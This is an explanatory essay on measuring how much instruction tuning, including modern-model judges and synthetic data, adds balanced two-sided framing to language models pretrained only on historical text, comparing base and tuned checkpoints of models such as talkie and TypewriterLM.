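# Measuring how much balanced framing instruction tuning adds to language models trained only on historical text

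## What is being compared, and why is a balanced answer hard to interpret?

A historical language model is pretrained only on text from before a fixed cutoff, such as the end of 1913 or 1930. Historians and computer scientists build these models to study how people wrote and reasoned before they knew what came next. Such projects often produce two versions of a model. The base model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it receives. The tuned model is the base model after further training on instructions and responses, and sometimes on preferences, so that it can answer questions. This tuning often involves a present-day AI system. When a tuned model presents both sides of a dispute, the habit may therefore come from the historical text or from the tuning, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

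A team at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of historical language models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. One of the team's published sample answers, about homosexuality, first describes condemnation and then the views of people who disagreed. It is unclear how much of this balance came from instruction tuning rather than from the historical text.

The balance could have come from writing of the period. In Germany, the physician Magnus Hirschfeld founded the Scientific-Humanitarian Committee in 1897. *The Significance of Hirschfeld's Thinking and his Homosexual Liberation Movement* (Numajiri, 2023) describes his long campaign against Paragraph 175, the law that punished sex between men, and his efforts to educate the public. In England, Edward Carpenter published *The Intermediate Sex*, a defence of same-sex love, in 1908. Reformers had to state the common view to argue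 against it, so a single book could contain both the condemnation and the reply.

There is some reason to doubt that this explanation is complete. Published text "skews educated and toward dominant viewpoints", according to a line from the Ranke-4B project's notes that a commenter quoted in iamwil's forum thread *History LLMs* (2025). Dissent on this subject was a small part of what publishers printed before 1913. A model could still have learned it, but would probably produce the condemnation far more often than the reply, unless the wording of the question or something in the tuning favoured the reply. One published answer is not enough to show how often the model produces each.

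### From a text predictor to a model that answers

In pretraining, a network learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion adjustable parameters, pretrained on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, with roughly two and a half passes through the text. Nothing in this stage teaches a model that a question calls for an answer. According to the notes for wal.sh's *presci-6L256d*, a much smaller model with a cutoff of 1543, "It continues text; it does not answer questions." Given "Should women have the vote?", a base model may produce a reply, a second question, or the rest of a speech in which the question was rhetorical.

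The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, and train the network to predict the response from the instruction. The pairs usually come from human annotators or a leading commercial model, and Luo and colleagues point out that either source brings in the modern outlook that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

Some developers add preference optimisation. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge (a person or another language model) picks the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. Over many rounds, a slight preference for answers that mention the other side is enough to make the model's answers more balanced, even if nobody writes a balanced answer at this stage.

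Developers of historical models know the danger and try in different ways to limit it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930, and concede that feedback from a modern AI judge "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". A filter can catch a mention of television in a tuning example, but it is much harder to flag a response that gives the case for a measure and then the case against, because that arrangement doesn't show when the response was written. Luo and colleagues argue more generally that removing explicit factual references is insufficient, since the leakage persists in the distribution of the language itself.

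### Why a historian would care

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a model trained on modern text has already learned what happened after the period being studied, and that no prompt fully removes this hindsight. They hope that models with a strict training cutoff will instead reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period, and make it possible to measure attitudes in periods when nobody ran opinion surveys. Levine and colleagues also want to learn how much of what people believe about language models in general actually reflects the web text that nearly all of them are trained on.

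Balance matters most for the first of these uses. Suppose a researcher asks a 1913 model a hundred questions about empire, religion and the position of women, and finds that it usually gives two sides. The researcher might conclude that readers in 1913 were used to hearing both. But if the tuning added the second side, the researcher has attributed a habit of the 2020s to 1913. The error would be hard to notice, because every sentence in the answers could be good period prose making arguments from the time.

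### Balanced framing and its near relations

Here, balanced framing means a single text that presents two or more opposed positions on a disputed question, with some support for each. Several other kinds of cautious answer resemble it. The table gives an invented example of each, all answering "Should women have the vote?", a question a writer might have faced around 1910.

| Kind of answer | Invented example | Why it is or is not balanced |
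|---|---|---|
| Balanced framing | "Its friends urge that women who pay taxes should have a voice in spending them. Its opponents reply that the vote rests on the duty of defence, which women do not bear." | Two opposed positions, a reason for each |
| Hedging | "I incline to think they should, though I would not speak with confidence." | One position, held loosely |
| Refusal | "I must decline to offer an opinion upon that subject." | No position |
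| Disclaimer | "Feeling runs high upon this matter, and the reader must judge for himself. Women should not have the vote." | A warning, then one position |
| Neutral description | "Women in New Zealand have voted for Parliament since 1893. In Great Britain they do not." | Facts about the subject, no argument |

Balanced framing presents more than one view, "each with some support." An answer that condemns homosexuality at length and adds that a few people think differently acknowledges a dispute, but it counts as balanced framing only if it also gives a reason for the dissenting view. The Ranke-4B answer has to meet the same requirement, so turning to dissenters is not sufficient by itself.

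Hedging is the most likely to be confused with balanced framing, because the two often occur together. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reproduces the tuned talkie model's reply when asked whether a second world war was coming. The reply says no, since "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but then warns of smouldering animosities in Europe, names China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints, and allows that a spark might fall at any moment. The simplest reading is that the model is hedging, since it makes one forecast and then expresses less confidence in it. But the warnings are also reasons for the opposite forecast, so a lenient reader could count the reply as balanced. Researchers would have to set a rule for such cases before looking at the answers.

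The same tuned model can also be one-sided. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* quotes a reply from talkie that calls talking pictures "overrated" and predicts that they may supplement silent films but will never replace them. Apart from that small concession, the reply makes no case for talking pictures. Tuning therefore did not make the model present two sides of every subject, so a useful measurement has to cover many questions.

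### The period had balanced forms of its own

Historical texts sometimes present both sides of a question, so a balanced answer is not necessarily a sign of contamination. On 20 May 1867, John Stuart Mill moved in the House of Commons to replace the word "man" with "person" in the Reform Bill, which would have let women vote in parliamentary elections on the same terms as men. Other members spoke for and against the amendment, and the House rejected it. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, printed the speeches one after another, so it gives both cases at length even though each speaker was partisan.

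The monthly reviews did something similar with essays. In June 1889 *The Nineteenth Century* printed "An Appeal Against Female Suffrage", which the novelist Mary Ward drafted and about a hundred women signed. The July issue carried replies by Millicent Garrett Fawcett and Margaret Dilke. Each is a campaigning piece, and the Appeal is a clear example of one-sided period prose, but a subscriber with both issues had both sides of the debate.

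In these two examples, different speakers present the two sides. A chatbot usually presents both sides itself, and the nearest period equivalents are probably the encyclopaedia entry, which surveys a controversy, and the law report, which may set out each party's argument before the judge's decision. Argumentative books also come close when the author states the opposing case fairly in order to refute it. A model trained on all these texts has had many chances to learn to present both sides without learning from a modern assistant.

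How much of this writing a model was trained on depends on its corpus. According to Luo and colleagues, Hansard supplies 193 million tokens, or 0.36 per cent, of TypewriterLM's corpus, and digitised books supply more than 99 per cent. Levine and colleagues list newspapers, periodicals and case law alongside books in talkie's corpus, so talkie may have been trained on more leading articles and judgments. These shares are a poor guide to behaviour, though, because books also contain debates and surveys, and the wording of a question can elicit a rare genre. For example, a prompt that sounds like an order paper may elicit parliamentary language even if little of the corpus comes from Parliament.

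A cutoff also doesn't show which part of the period an answer reflects. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* asked talkie a hundred times what year it was, and the median reply fell around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. It also found that the tone of a prompt could move the model's verse towards the eighteenth century or towards the 1920s. On votes for women, the amount of balance to expect depends heavily on the date. An answer in the manner of 1860 would reflect a time before Mill's amendment, when few British writers treated the question as open, while one in the manner of 1910 would come from the middle of a national campaign.

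Tuning can also teach a model period habits. The same historian thinks that talkie's conversational manner owes much to the Victorian etiquette manuals in its tuning data, and is closer to that of a late Victorian parlour than the base model's is. Luo and colleagues took fifteen of their tuning dialogues from Hansard debates of 1853 to 1864, using the original speeches word for word as the model's replies. Tuning on those dialogues trains a model to give one member's side at a time. A change between the base model and the tuned model is therefore a sign that tuning had an effect, but showing that the effect was modern takes more evidence.

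### Asking the model that nobody tuned

A balanced answer could therefore have arisen in at least two ways, and reading it more closely won't show which. To tell them apart, we need an idea of how the model would have answered the same question without the tuning.

The relevant standard is the pattern this particular network learned from its corpus. A historian's sense of the period could serve as a substitute, but nobody has read all 54 billion tokens. A modern model made to imitate period prose is a worse substitute. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a contemporary model examples of period prose did not make its output consistent with period style. When they fine-tuned a model on such prose, its output could fool an automated judge, but human evaluators could still tell it from authentic text. They tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of historical perspectives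 may require pretraining on period prose.

Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture but trained on web text instead of the old books. Comparing the two base models would show how the choice of corpus affects balance, but not how instruction tuning does, since neither model has been tuned.

The base model of the historical pair is the closest thing to the missing standard. It has the same architecture as the tuned model and was trained on the same books, including any later text that the filters missed. The filters do miss some, since talkie has knowledge of the United Nations, which was founded fifteen years after its cutoff. Because both checkpoints share this pretraining leakage, it cannot by itself explain why one presents two sides and the other does not.

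One way to test whether tuning adds the balance is to put the same question to the base model, the checkpoint that was never tuned, by having it continue a text that raises the subject of homosexuality. If it moves from the condemnation to the dissenters and their reasons about as often as the tuned model does, tuning explains little of the balance. If it consistently condemns and stops there, tuning is the most likely cause. The base and tuned checkpoints of both talkie and TypewriterLM are public, so anyone with the hardware can run this comparison.

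## How were the existing historical models tuned, and where could modern balance have entered?

If a tuned model gives both sides more often than its base model, tuning could have added the balance in four ways. A modern model may have written the responses that the historical model learned to imitate. It may have compared the historical model's own answers, with training then favouring the ones it rated higher. It may only have selected the training examples, without changing their text. Or the developers may have tuned on period manuals and encyclopaedias written in a balanced register, in which case the added balance came from the period texts. Most of the existing models were open to more than one of these routes.

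### Responses from a modern model

GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model that Michael Hla pretrained on text from before 1900, learned to answer questions from responses written by a modern language model. Luo and colleagues note that the modern model generated these responses freely, whereas the responses used to tune their own TypewriterLM had to follow a strict vocabulary rule. A model tuned on such responses learns their length and the order of their arguments as well as their words. If the modern model answered "Is the factory system a blessing?" with the benefits, then the evils, then a mild conclusion, GPT-1900 would learn that order too. Telling the modern model to write like a Victorian would change the wording but might not change the order.

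Trip Venturella pretrained Mr. Chatterbox, a model with about 340 million parameters, on 28,035 British Library books from 1837 to 1899. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, recounts that Venturella first tried to tune it on plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, which supplied too few pairs, and then on dialogue extracted from the books, which gave poor results. Venturella then succeeded with synthetic conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small commercial models. Willison thinks this dilutes the claim that nothing from after 1899 went into the model. The demonstration page, *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)*, still attributes the chatbot's "vocabulary, ideas, and worldview" to nineteenth-century literature, which at best describes the pretraining.

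The change of material probably affected balance as well as fluency. A character in a Shaw play usually argues one side of a dispute, so a model tuned on the plays would have been trained to do the same, whereas a modern assistant asked about that dispute often presents both sides. Mr. Chatterbox is a poor model for measuring this effect, though, because Willison found it hard to get any useful answer from it.

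### Preferences of a modern judge

Levine and colleagues wanted to avoid copying a modern assistant, so they did not use ready-made instruction data and built their own three-stage tuning process.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on question-and-response pairs made from period books with a regular structure: etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopaedias, and collections of poems and fables. These books are easy to convert because a heading can become the question and the entry beneath it the response.

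Levine and colleagues next used preference optimisation. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, answering a request for information and carrying on a conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the model's answers. The training method was online DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers generated by the current model instead of a fixed collection. During this stage, Claude's average rating of talkie's instruction following on held-out prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Because Claude supplied both the training signal and the rating, the rise shows that talkie learned to write answers that Claude rates highly, but it is little evidence that those answers stayed true to the period.

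Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on multi-turn chats between itself and Claude Opus 4.6 to fix minor flaws in its conversation. They used rejection sampling, generating many chats and keeping only those that passed some test, but they do not specify the test or who applied it. If they trained talkie to predict only its own turns, as is common, the words were talkie's own, but Claude Opus 4.6 had steered the conversations.

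A simple calculation shows how far a judge's slight taste for balance could move the model. Suppose that every answer to a question is either balanced or one-sided, that the judge cares about nothing else, and that it picks the balanced answer out of a mixed pair with probability p. DPO has a setting, β, that controls how closely the model stays to the version it started from. If training reached the exact optimum of the DPO objective, the odds of a balanced answer would change like this:

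new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If p = 0.55 and β = 0.1, which are invented figures, the multiplier is about 7.4. A model that gave a balanced answer 20 per cent of the time would then give one about 65 per cent of the time, although the judge preferred balance in only 55 of every 100 pairs. At p = 0.5, the rate would stay at 20 per cent. This is not an estimate for talkie, because real training usually stops well short of the optimum, and Levine and colleagues publish neither β nor a breakdown of the judge's choices. But it shows why a bias too weak to notice in single comparisons could still be obvious in the tuned model.

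If the judge rates thorough answers as better responses to the instruction, presenting a second side will often help an answer win, even if the judge does not reward balance itself.

There is some evidence that this kind of training changed how talkie laid out its answers. After reinforcement learning, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered or bulleted articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning, not the period books, so the habit apparently came from the judge's preferences rather than from imitating modern text. They report no comparable effect on balance. They hope eventually to use historical base models as judges, which would replace Claude's preferences with ones learned from period text.

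### Selection among period passages

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern wording out of the responses altogether. Under their lexical grounding rule, every word in a response must appear either in its source passage or on a short list of permitted function words, such as articles, pronouns, auxiliary verbs and conjunctions. Any number must appear in the passage itself. A program discards every response that fails, after allowing for some inflected forms and for scanning errors such as broken or fused words.

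This is a strong barrier to modern vocabulary. But the rule concerns which words a response contains, and places no limit on how the response arranges them. Take an invented passage by an opponent of women's suffrage:

> "The friends of the measure hold that taxation without a vote is unjust. They deceive others and themselves, for the vote is a duty and belongs to those who defend the State."

The following invented response would pass:

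> "The friends of the measure hold that taxation without a vote is unjust, but others hold that the vote is a duty and belongs to those who defend the State."

Every word in the response except "but" comes from the passage. The passage states one side to refute it, while the response gives a reason for each side and leaves the matter open. Luo and colleagues say their responses come directly from the source documents, so rearrangement on this scale may be rare. They do not name the model or method that assembled the responses.

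A modern model influenced which extracts TypewriterLM learned from, even if every response was an exact extract. Luo and colleagues made History-LIMA, the smaller of their two datasets, by having an LLM judge rank candidate examples by the quality of the response and how well it could stand alone, then keeping the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote instructions to fit the responses, and human annotators reviewed them for historical coherence and leaked knowledge. Selecting responses that stand alone could favour balance without anyone intending it, because a fair summary of a dispute probably stands alone better than a partisan's reply to an opponent.

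A small preference for balance in the ranking can raise the share of balanced passages in the training set, even if every word comes from before 1913. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of the candidates are balanced, and that the judge keeps 30 per cent of those but only 15 per cent of the rest. Balanced passages would then make up about 18 per cent of the training set, nearly double their original share.

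The wording of the instructions also matters. If Claude Opus pairs a passage that gives both sides of the suffrage question with "State the arguments for and against votes for women", the historical model learns to give both sides on request. Pairing the same passage with "Should women have the vote?" teaches it to give both sides unasked. Both instructions are historically coherent and neither leaks modern knowledge, so the annotators would have had no reason to object to either.

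For the larger dataset, History-SelfInstruct, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their own base model on the 1,000 History-LIMA pairs in reverse, so that it learned to write an instruction for a given response. They ran this model on a large stock of grounded responses, again used an LLM judge, this time to filter the results for coherence, and kept 287,860 pairs. A historical model therefore wrote these instructions, but it had learned how from examples by Claude Opus.

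Luo and colleagues tuned a separate version of TypewriterLM on each dataset. Both times they used LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of added weights, to limit drift from the pretrained model. They trained the History-LIMA version for fifteen passes over its examples and the History-SelfInstruct version for one. They used no preference optimisation on either version, so no modern judge rewarded TypewriterLM's own answers the way Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded talkie's. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 could have leaked into the model undetected by their tests, because finding them would require eliciting and judging specific responses.

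Selection can also work by removing material. To make a foundation for models that reason about physics, Hla filtered strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments" out of the tuning data for one version of GPT-1900, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. The remaining 32,489 conversations give the model few examples of taking a side. If asked about Home Rule for Ireland, it might describe the issue neutrally or present the case for each side, and a historian would be mistaken to treat that restraint as a trait of the 1890s.

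### Balance from the period's own reference works

Tuning can add balance even when no modern model is involved. The talkie base model probably writes like an encyclopaedia mainly when a prompt looks like the start of an entry. Fine-tuning it on questions paired with encyclopaedia entries would make it more likely to answer any question that way. If an entry on free trade sets out each side's position, the tuned model may do the same when asked about another controversy. Its answers would then be more balanced than the base model's, but in a way a reader in 1910 would have recognised.

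The reference works could just as well have the opposite effect. An etiquette manual gives one correct way to leave a card, a recipe presents no opposing view, and a fable usually ends in a single moral. Levine and colleagues do not say how much each kind of book contributed. Luo and colleagues also made a version of History-LIMA with thirty added dialogues, some of them from catechisms, which give one authorised answer to each question. Without a measurement, it is hard to predict even whether such material makes a model more or less balanced.

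Comparing talkie's base and tuned checkpoints would measure the combined influence of Victorian reference works and two Claude models. A checkpoint from just after the fine-tuning on period books would let researchers measure the two influences separately.

### Which checkpoints are available

Ranke-4B, whose answer about homosexuality raised the question of balance, has the tuning that is hardest to trace. Göttlich and colleagues aim for "uncontaminated bootstrapping", teaching the model to chat while interfering as little as possible with the normative judgements it acquired in pretraining. That is the right aim for a study of balance, because deciding that a dissenting view deserves a hearing is partly a normative judgement. But readers can't infer from this aim who wrote the instructions and responses, or whether a modern judge ranked them. Daily.dev, a news site for developers, reported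 that the team would publish its pretraining data, checkpoints and code, with controlled access to sensitive material. As of May 2026 the team had not yet released them, so outside researchers could not test the published answer against the base model.

The table sets out the pairs and their recipes.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Public checkpoints | Source of instructions | Source of responses | Modern judge or filter |
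|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | End of 1930 | Base, tuned | Period reference works, synthetic prompts, chats with Claude Opus 4.6 | Period reference works, then talkie's own answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 for DPO; unspecified test for the chats |
| TypewriterLM (History-LIMA) | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Base, tuned | Claude Opus | Period passages under the grounding rule | Unnamed LLM judge ranks examples |
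| TypewriterLM (History-SelfInstruct) | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Base, tuned | The TypewriterLM base model, fine-tuned on History-LIMA | Period passages under the grounding rule | Unnamed LLM judge filters pairs |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | Base, several tuned versions, many drafts | Unspecified | A modern language model | Opinions filtered out of the "safe" version |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 | Tuned | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | None reported |
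| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | None as of May 2026 | Unspecified in project summaries | Unspecified in project summaries | Unspecified in project summaries |

More historical models have since appeared, but few have a documented tuned version. Hla has added *GPT-1905*, which is the same size as GPT-1900 but has a cutoff five years later. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a base model with 340 million parameters that cost about $80, and mentions another chat model, Violet-1B4-Chat. A course project has replicated Mr. Chatterbox as *Mr. Chatterbox (340M)*, again using synthetic conversations in a nineteenth-century register. Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger talkie, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but there was no sign of a release by early December.

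In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) presents the newest model, a Classical Chinese base model with 983 million parameters, and promises to release it. The open collections of old Chinese texts carry no publication dates, so Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books as earlier or later than 1840, mostly from their titles, catalogue entries and opening characters. The corpus contains no text written by Claude, but a modern model still helped select its contents before any tuning. A base model and a tuned model built on that corpus would both carry the effects of that selection.

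Intermediate checkpoints are scarcer, and they would be more useful here than another small base model. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, talkie-lm offers the base model, the tuned model and the modern twin, but no checkpoints from between the stages of tuning. Levine and colleagues published the base and tuned models under a permissive licence, in files of 53.1 and 26.6 gigabytes. The size difference suggests they stored the base model's weights at twice the numerical precision, so researchers should load both models at the same precision before comparing them.

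Hla has posted dozens of experimental GPT-1900 checkpoints under the account name mhla, in *GPT-1900 Drafts*, including one labelled "sft-period" and one labelled "sft-modern", where "sft" stands for supervised fine-tuning. The labels suggest that these are the same base model, tuned on period material in one case and modern material in the other. If so, comparing the two would give a better estimate of how much balance the modern material adds than comparing a base model with a single tuned model. The listing includes no training recipes, however, so a researcher would first have to confirm with Hla what each checkpoint was trained on.

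Hla continued pretraining the "safe" GPT-1900 on pre-1905 physics texts before tuning it on conversations, so its proper control is the checkpoint from just after the physics training. Comparing it with the original base model would count the effects of that training as effects of instruction tuning. He has published such a physics checkpoint for a related line of models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so saving intermediate checkpoints is practical even for a small project.

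Researchers could make talkie's missing checkpoint. Reference works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States, so a team could fine-tune the base model only on question-and-answer pairs drawn from such works and stop before any Claude model judged an answer. The result would not exactly match the original stage, because the choice of books and the method of turning them into questions would differ.

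## What does the difference between the two checkpoints measure?

To compare the two checkpoints, researchers need one number for each. B(model, format, sampling) is the share of a model's answers that scorers count as balanced, averaged over a fixed list of disputed questions. The format is the wrapping in which a question reaches the model, and the sampling settings control how a program draws each word from the model's probabilities. A team that draws 20 answers to each of 100 questions would work out the balanced share for every question, then average the 100 shares. The raw difference is

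D = B(tuned, format, sampling) − B(base, format, sampling)

Both models need the same format and sampling, because changing either can change B even when the model stays the same. With both held constant, D estimates the combined effect of everything the developers did after pretraining. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues have published D for balanced framing.

### What goes into the difference

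Tuning can raise the rate of balanced answers without teaching the model anything about balance. The corpus may already have taught it to meet a question about free trade with both cases, and the base model may rarely do so only because it rarely treats the prompt as a question. Elicitation is tuning that brings out such a habit. The period register is the balance that encyclopaedias and other period reference works in the tuning data add. The modern share is the part that comes from modern data, judges or models. So

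D = elicitation + period register + modern share

The register and the modern share together make up the excess balance, which is the balance beyond what the period corpus would lead the model to produce on the same question.

Any of these terms can be negative, since catechisms and etiquette manuals may make a model more dogmatic. Suppose D is 30 percentage points. In one case, elicitation contributes 25 points, the register 5 and modern material 0. In another, elicitation contributes 5, the register −5 and modern material 30. A historian could treat most of the added balance as a habit of the period in the first case, but none of it in the second. Asking more questions would measure D more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

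Elicitation can have a large effect. Luo and colleagues asked historical models whether they knew of particular events, and a modern model judged the replies. Under the more lenient of two criteria, a reply had to add some accurate detail to the description in the question. The base talkie did so for 8.8 per cent of events before its cutoff, and the tuned talkie for 53.3 per cent. Talkie's tuning data included encyclopaedias, which may have taught it some of the events. But TypewriterLM's score rose from 6.1 to 20.5 per cent after tuning on only about 1,000 examples, which can hardly have covered the 80 or so extra events. It probably learned most of them in pretraining but didn't produce them when asked before tuning. A base model could likewise have a tendency to give both sides that doesn't show until it is tuned.

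Preference optimisation blurs the line between elicitation and the modern share. Talkie wrote all the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared, so the judge could only favour patterns that talkie already produced, and any resulting balance could be called elicited. But the judge also influenced how often talkie produced those patterns, which is what B measures. Any increase beyond what a judge with period tastes would have caused belongs to the modern share.

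In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern commercial model, and measured whether their views of past morals changed. While preparing the material, they asked both models to complete sentences on subjects such as euthanasia and married women's paid work with a moral judgement. GPT-5.5 took no side in 94 of 300 attempts. Avoiding a verdict is different from presenting both sides, but this reluctance to choose could plausibly affect a historical model if a similar system wrote or ranked answers for its instruction tuning.

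### When the base model is a fair control

The base model has to understand the question well enough to answer it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both talkie checkpoints on a benchmark of 866 questions built from texts of 1831 to 1930. One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the authentic period answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. In the other, the model writes its own answer, and Claude models compare it with period text and other reference answers.

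The two tests rank the checkpoints differently. On tasks such as writing a passage to suit a given author and date, the base model scored 24.9 per cent on the probability test and the tuned model 23.8. When the models had to write the passage, the base model scored 12.6 out of 100 and the tuned model 32.9. On questions of knowledge and inference, the base model scored 44.0 per cent on the probability test and the tuned model 25.1. The base model therefore seems to have learned at least as much about the period as the tuned model, but it is much worse at writing an answer on request. A low B(base) could come from that weakness rather than from one-sidedness.

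A Claude model had also judged talkie's answers during tuning, so the tuned model may have gained points by learning to write answers that this kind of judge scores highly. But Underwood and colleagues checked the scale against human readers and found that the chance of a reader preferring the higher-scoring model rose from 50 per cent by about 5 percentage points for every ten points between the two models. With a gap of 20 points, readers would prefer the tuned model's passages about 60 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the scores suggest.

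Tuning also made the answers sound older. The base model's free answers read on average as if written 30 years after the date in the question, and the tuned model's about 13 years after. For a question set in 1880, that means roughly 1910 and 1893. Since the expected balance depends on the date, D could be positive or negative just because tuning moved the model to a different part of the period its training text covers. Putting a year in the prompt may not fix this, since the benchmark's questions already specified one.

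Even a base model that understands the question may continue it with something other than an answer. To see how much this matters, let a be the share of outputs that address the question, and b the share of those that are balanced. For a single question,

balanced share = a × b

Suppose that the base model addresses the question 40 per cent of the time, the tuned model always does, and a quarter of each model's relevant answers are balanced. The overall rates of balanced answers are then 10 and 25 per cent, so D is 15 points, even though the two models are equally balanced when they answer. Reporting a and b separately would reveal this, but it wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because the cases in which a base model answers may be unusual. A prompt that sounds like a speech, for example, may draw more answers and more partisan ones.

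### The corpus, the base model and the tuned model

Three rates are easy to confuse. The corpus rate is the share of training passages on a question that give both sides. The base rate is how often the base model gives both sides when it continues a prompt, and the tuned rate is how often the tuned model does when it replies. Researchers can estimate the last two by sampling the models. To estimate the corpus rate, they would have to search the training text for passages on the question, draw a random sample and score it by the same rule as the models' answers. If 20 per cent of 400 sampled passages were balanced, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way.

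The researchers would also have to decide where a passage ends. Splitting a sample of Hansard into single speeches would give a lower corpus rate than splitting it into whole debates. The comparison would be fairest if the passages were about as long as the models' answers.

The base rate may differ from the corpus rate because the model learns more from some texts than from others. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books and papers was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Conventional transcription software struggles with complicated layouts, so newspapers printed in columns were probably transcribed less accurately than books. If newspapers carried more of the two-sided reporting, the model would have learned less of it than a count of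 passages suggests. Luo and colleagues also dropped every paragraph shorter than 100 characters from their largest source, which would remove a brief objection in a printed dialogue but keep the long speech it interrupted.

Which texts survived matters if researchers must estimate the corpus rate from a different collection or want to draw conclusions about the period itself. Libraries kept bound volumes more reliably than handbills, and Yakura and colleagues point out that digitisation, transcription and the choice of training texts can compound such gaps. Even a base model that reproduces its corpus faithfully may therefore misrepresent what people printed, let alone what they believed.

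Researchers should report all three rates if they can, because each measures something different. The base rate is the right comparison for the effect of tuning, but the corpus rate supports claims about how writers in 1910 handled disputes better than either model's rate does. If the corpus rate is well above the base rate, the base model may be capable of balanced answers that the prompt has not brought out.

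### Leakage in pretraining

A base model that has read modern text is a weaker control. An earlier 7-billion-parameter talkie, asked about the US president in 1936, named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that such knowledge can come from misdated modern documents, or from later introductions and footnotes in old books. The introductions are a particular concern for balance, because an editor reprinting a suffrage pamphlet has reason to explain both sides to readers who no longer know the dispute.

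Luo and colleagues found another way for later text to enter the training data. Their largest source sometimes dates a serial by its first year, so volumes printed long after 1913 passed the filter. One version of TypewriterLM contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a late volume of the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789. Questions about later events can expose this kind of leak. Leaked social values, which Luo and colleagues could not rule out, are harder to detect, because a text from 1970 could make an answer about women's suffrage more even-handed without the answer mentioning anything that happened after 1913.

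Leakage that raises both rates equally cancels out of D, even though it makes both models look more balanced than the period was. But tuning can change how much leaked material appears in a model's answers. Of 1,025 events after 1930, the base talkie met the lenient recall criterion for about three (0.3 per cent) and the tuned talkie for about nine (0.9 per cent). These counts are too small to support a conclusion, and the additional facts could have come from the tuning itself.

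Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested the interaction on modern models. They planted five copies of mathematics and coding test items early in a further pretraining run of 25 billion tokens, then tuned both the contaminated models and clean ones on leak-free data. The advantage from the planted items could be close to zero by the end of pretraining, but the leak still mattered after tuning, and more so in larger models. Supervised fine-tuning led the larger models to memorise more, while reinforcement learning turned the leak into more general ability. Test items differ from social attitudes, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that leakage cancels out. Some of what looks like elicitation in D could be modern balance already in the base model that tuning brought out.

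The tuned model needs its own check because one validity requirement that Yakura and colleagues set for experiments with historical models is that the cutoff must hold in the system as people use it, not only in the base model. Modern information can enter through prompts, retrieval tools and safety filters as well as training data, and telling the model to stay in period cannot show that none has entered. For a study of balance, this means calculating B(tuned) from downloaded weights, without a hidden instruction such as "be fair to all sides". Researchers could test a public chat service separately to see what its other components add.

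They should also name the exact checkpoint. Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie in their experiment as instruction-tuned in one appendix, but write in another that it had no instruction tuning. This ambiguity may be minor for their question about human attitudes, but it would make a study of tuning impossible to interpret.

### Further controls

More checkpoints would allow researchers to divide D into smaller parts. The table shows what each comparison would isolate.

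| Comparison | What it isolates | What can still confuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tuned only on period material, minus base model | Elicitation and period register together | Leakage that tuning brings out |
| Fully tuned model, minus checkpoint tuned only on period material | Modern share | Effects of further training in general |
| Checkpoint after each stage, minus the one before | Contribution of that stage | The order of the stages |
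| D for talkie, minus D for TypewriterLM | Looser tuning against stricter tuning | Size, cutoff, corpus and training method |
| talkie-web-13b-base, minus the 1930 base model | Choice of pretraining corpus | Subject matter as well as date |

A checkpoint tuned only on period material would be the most valuable, but it would not separate elicitation from the register of the reference books. To separate them, a developer could tune the model on conversations the model itself had generated. N8Programs began this way in *talkie-box*. The base talkie model continued seed prompts into conversations, and the best of these became the first tuning set. A rise in balance after that stage would mostly reflect elicitation, apart from any influence of the seed prompts and the selection of conversations.

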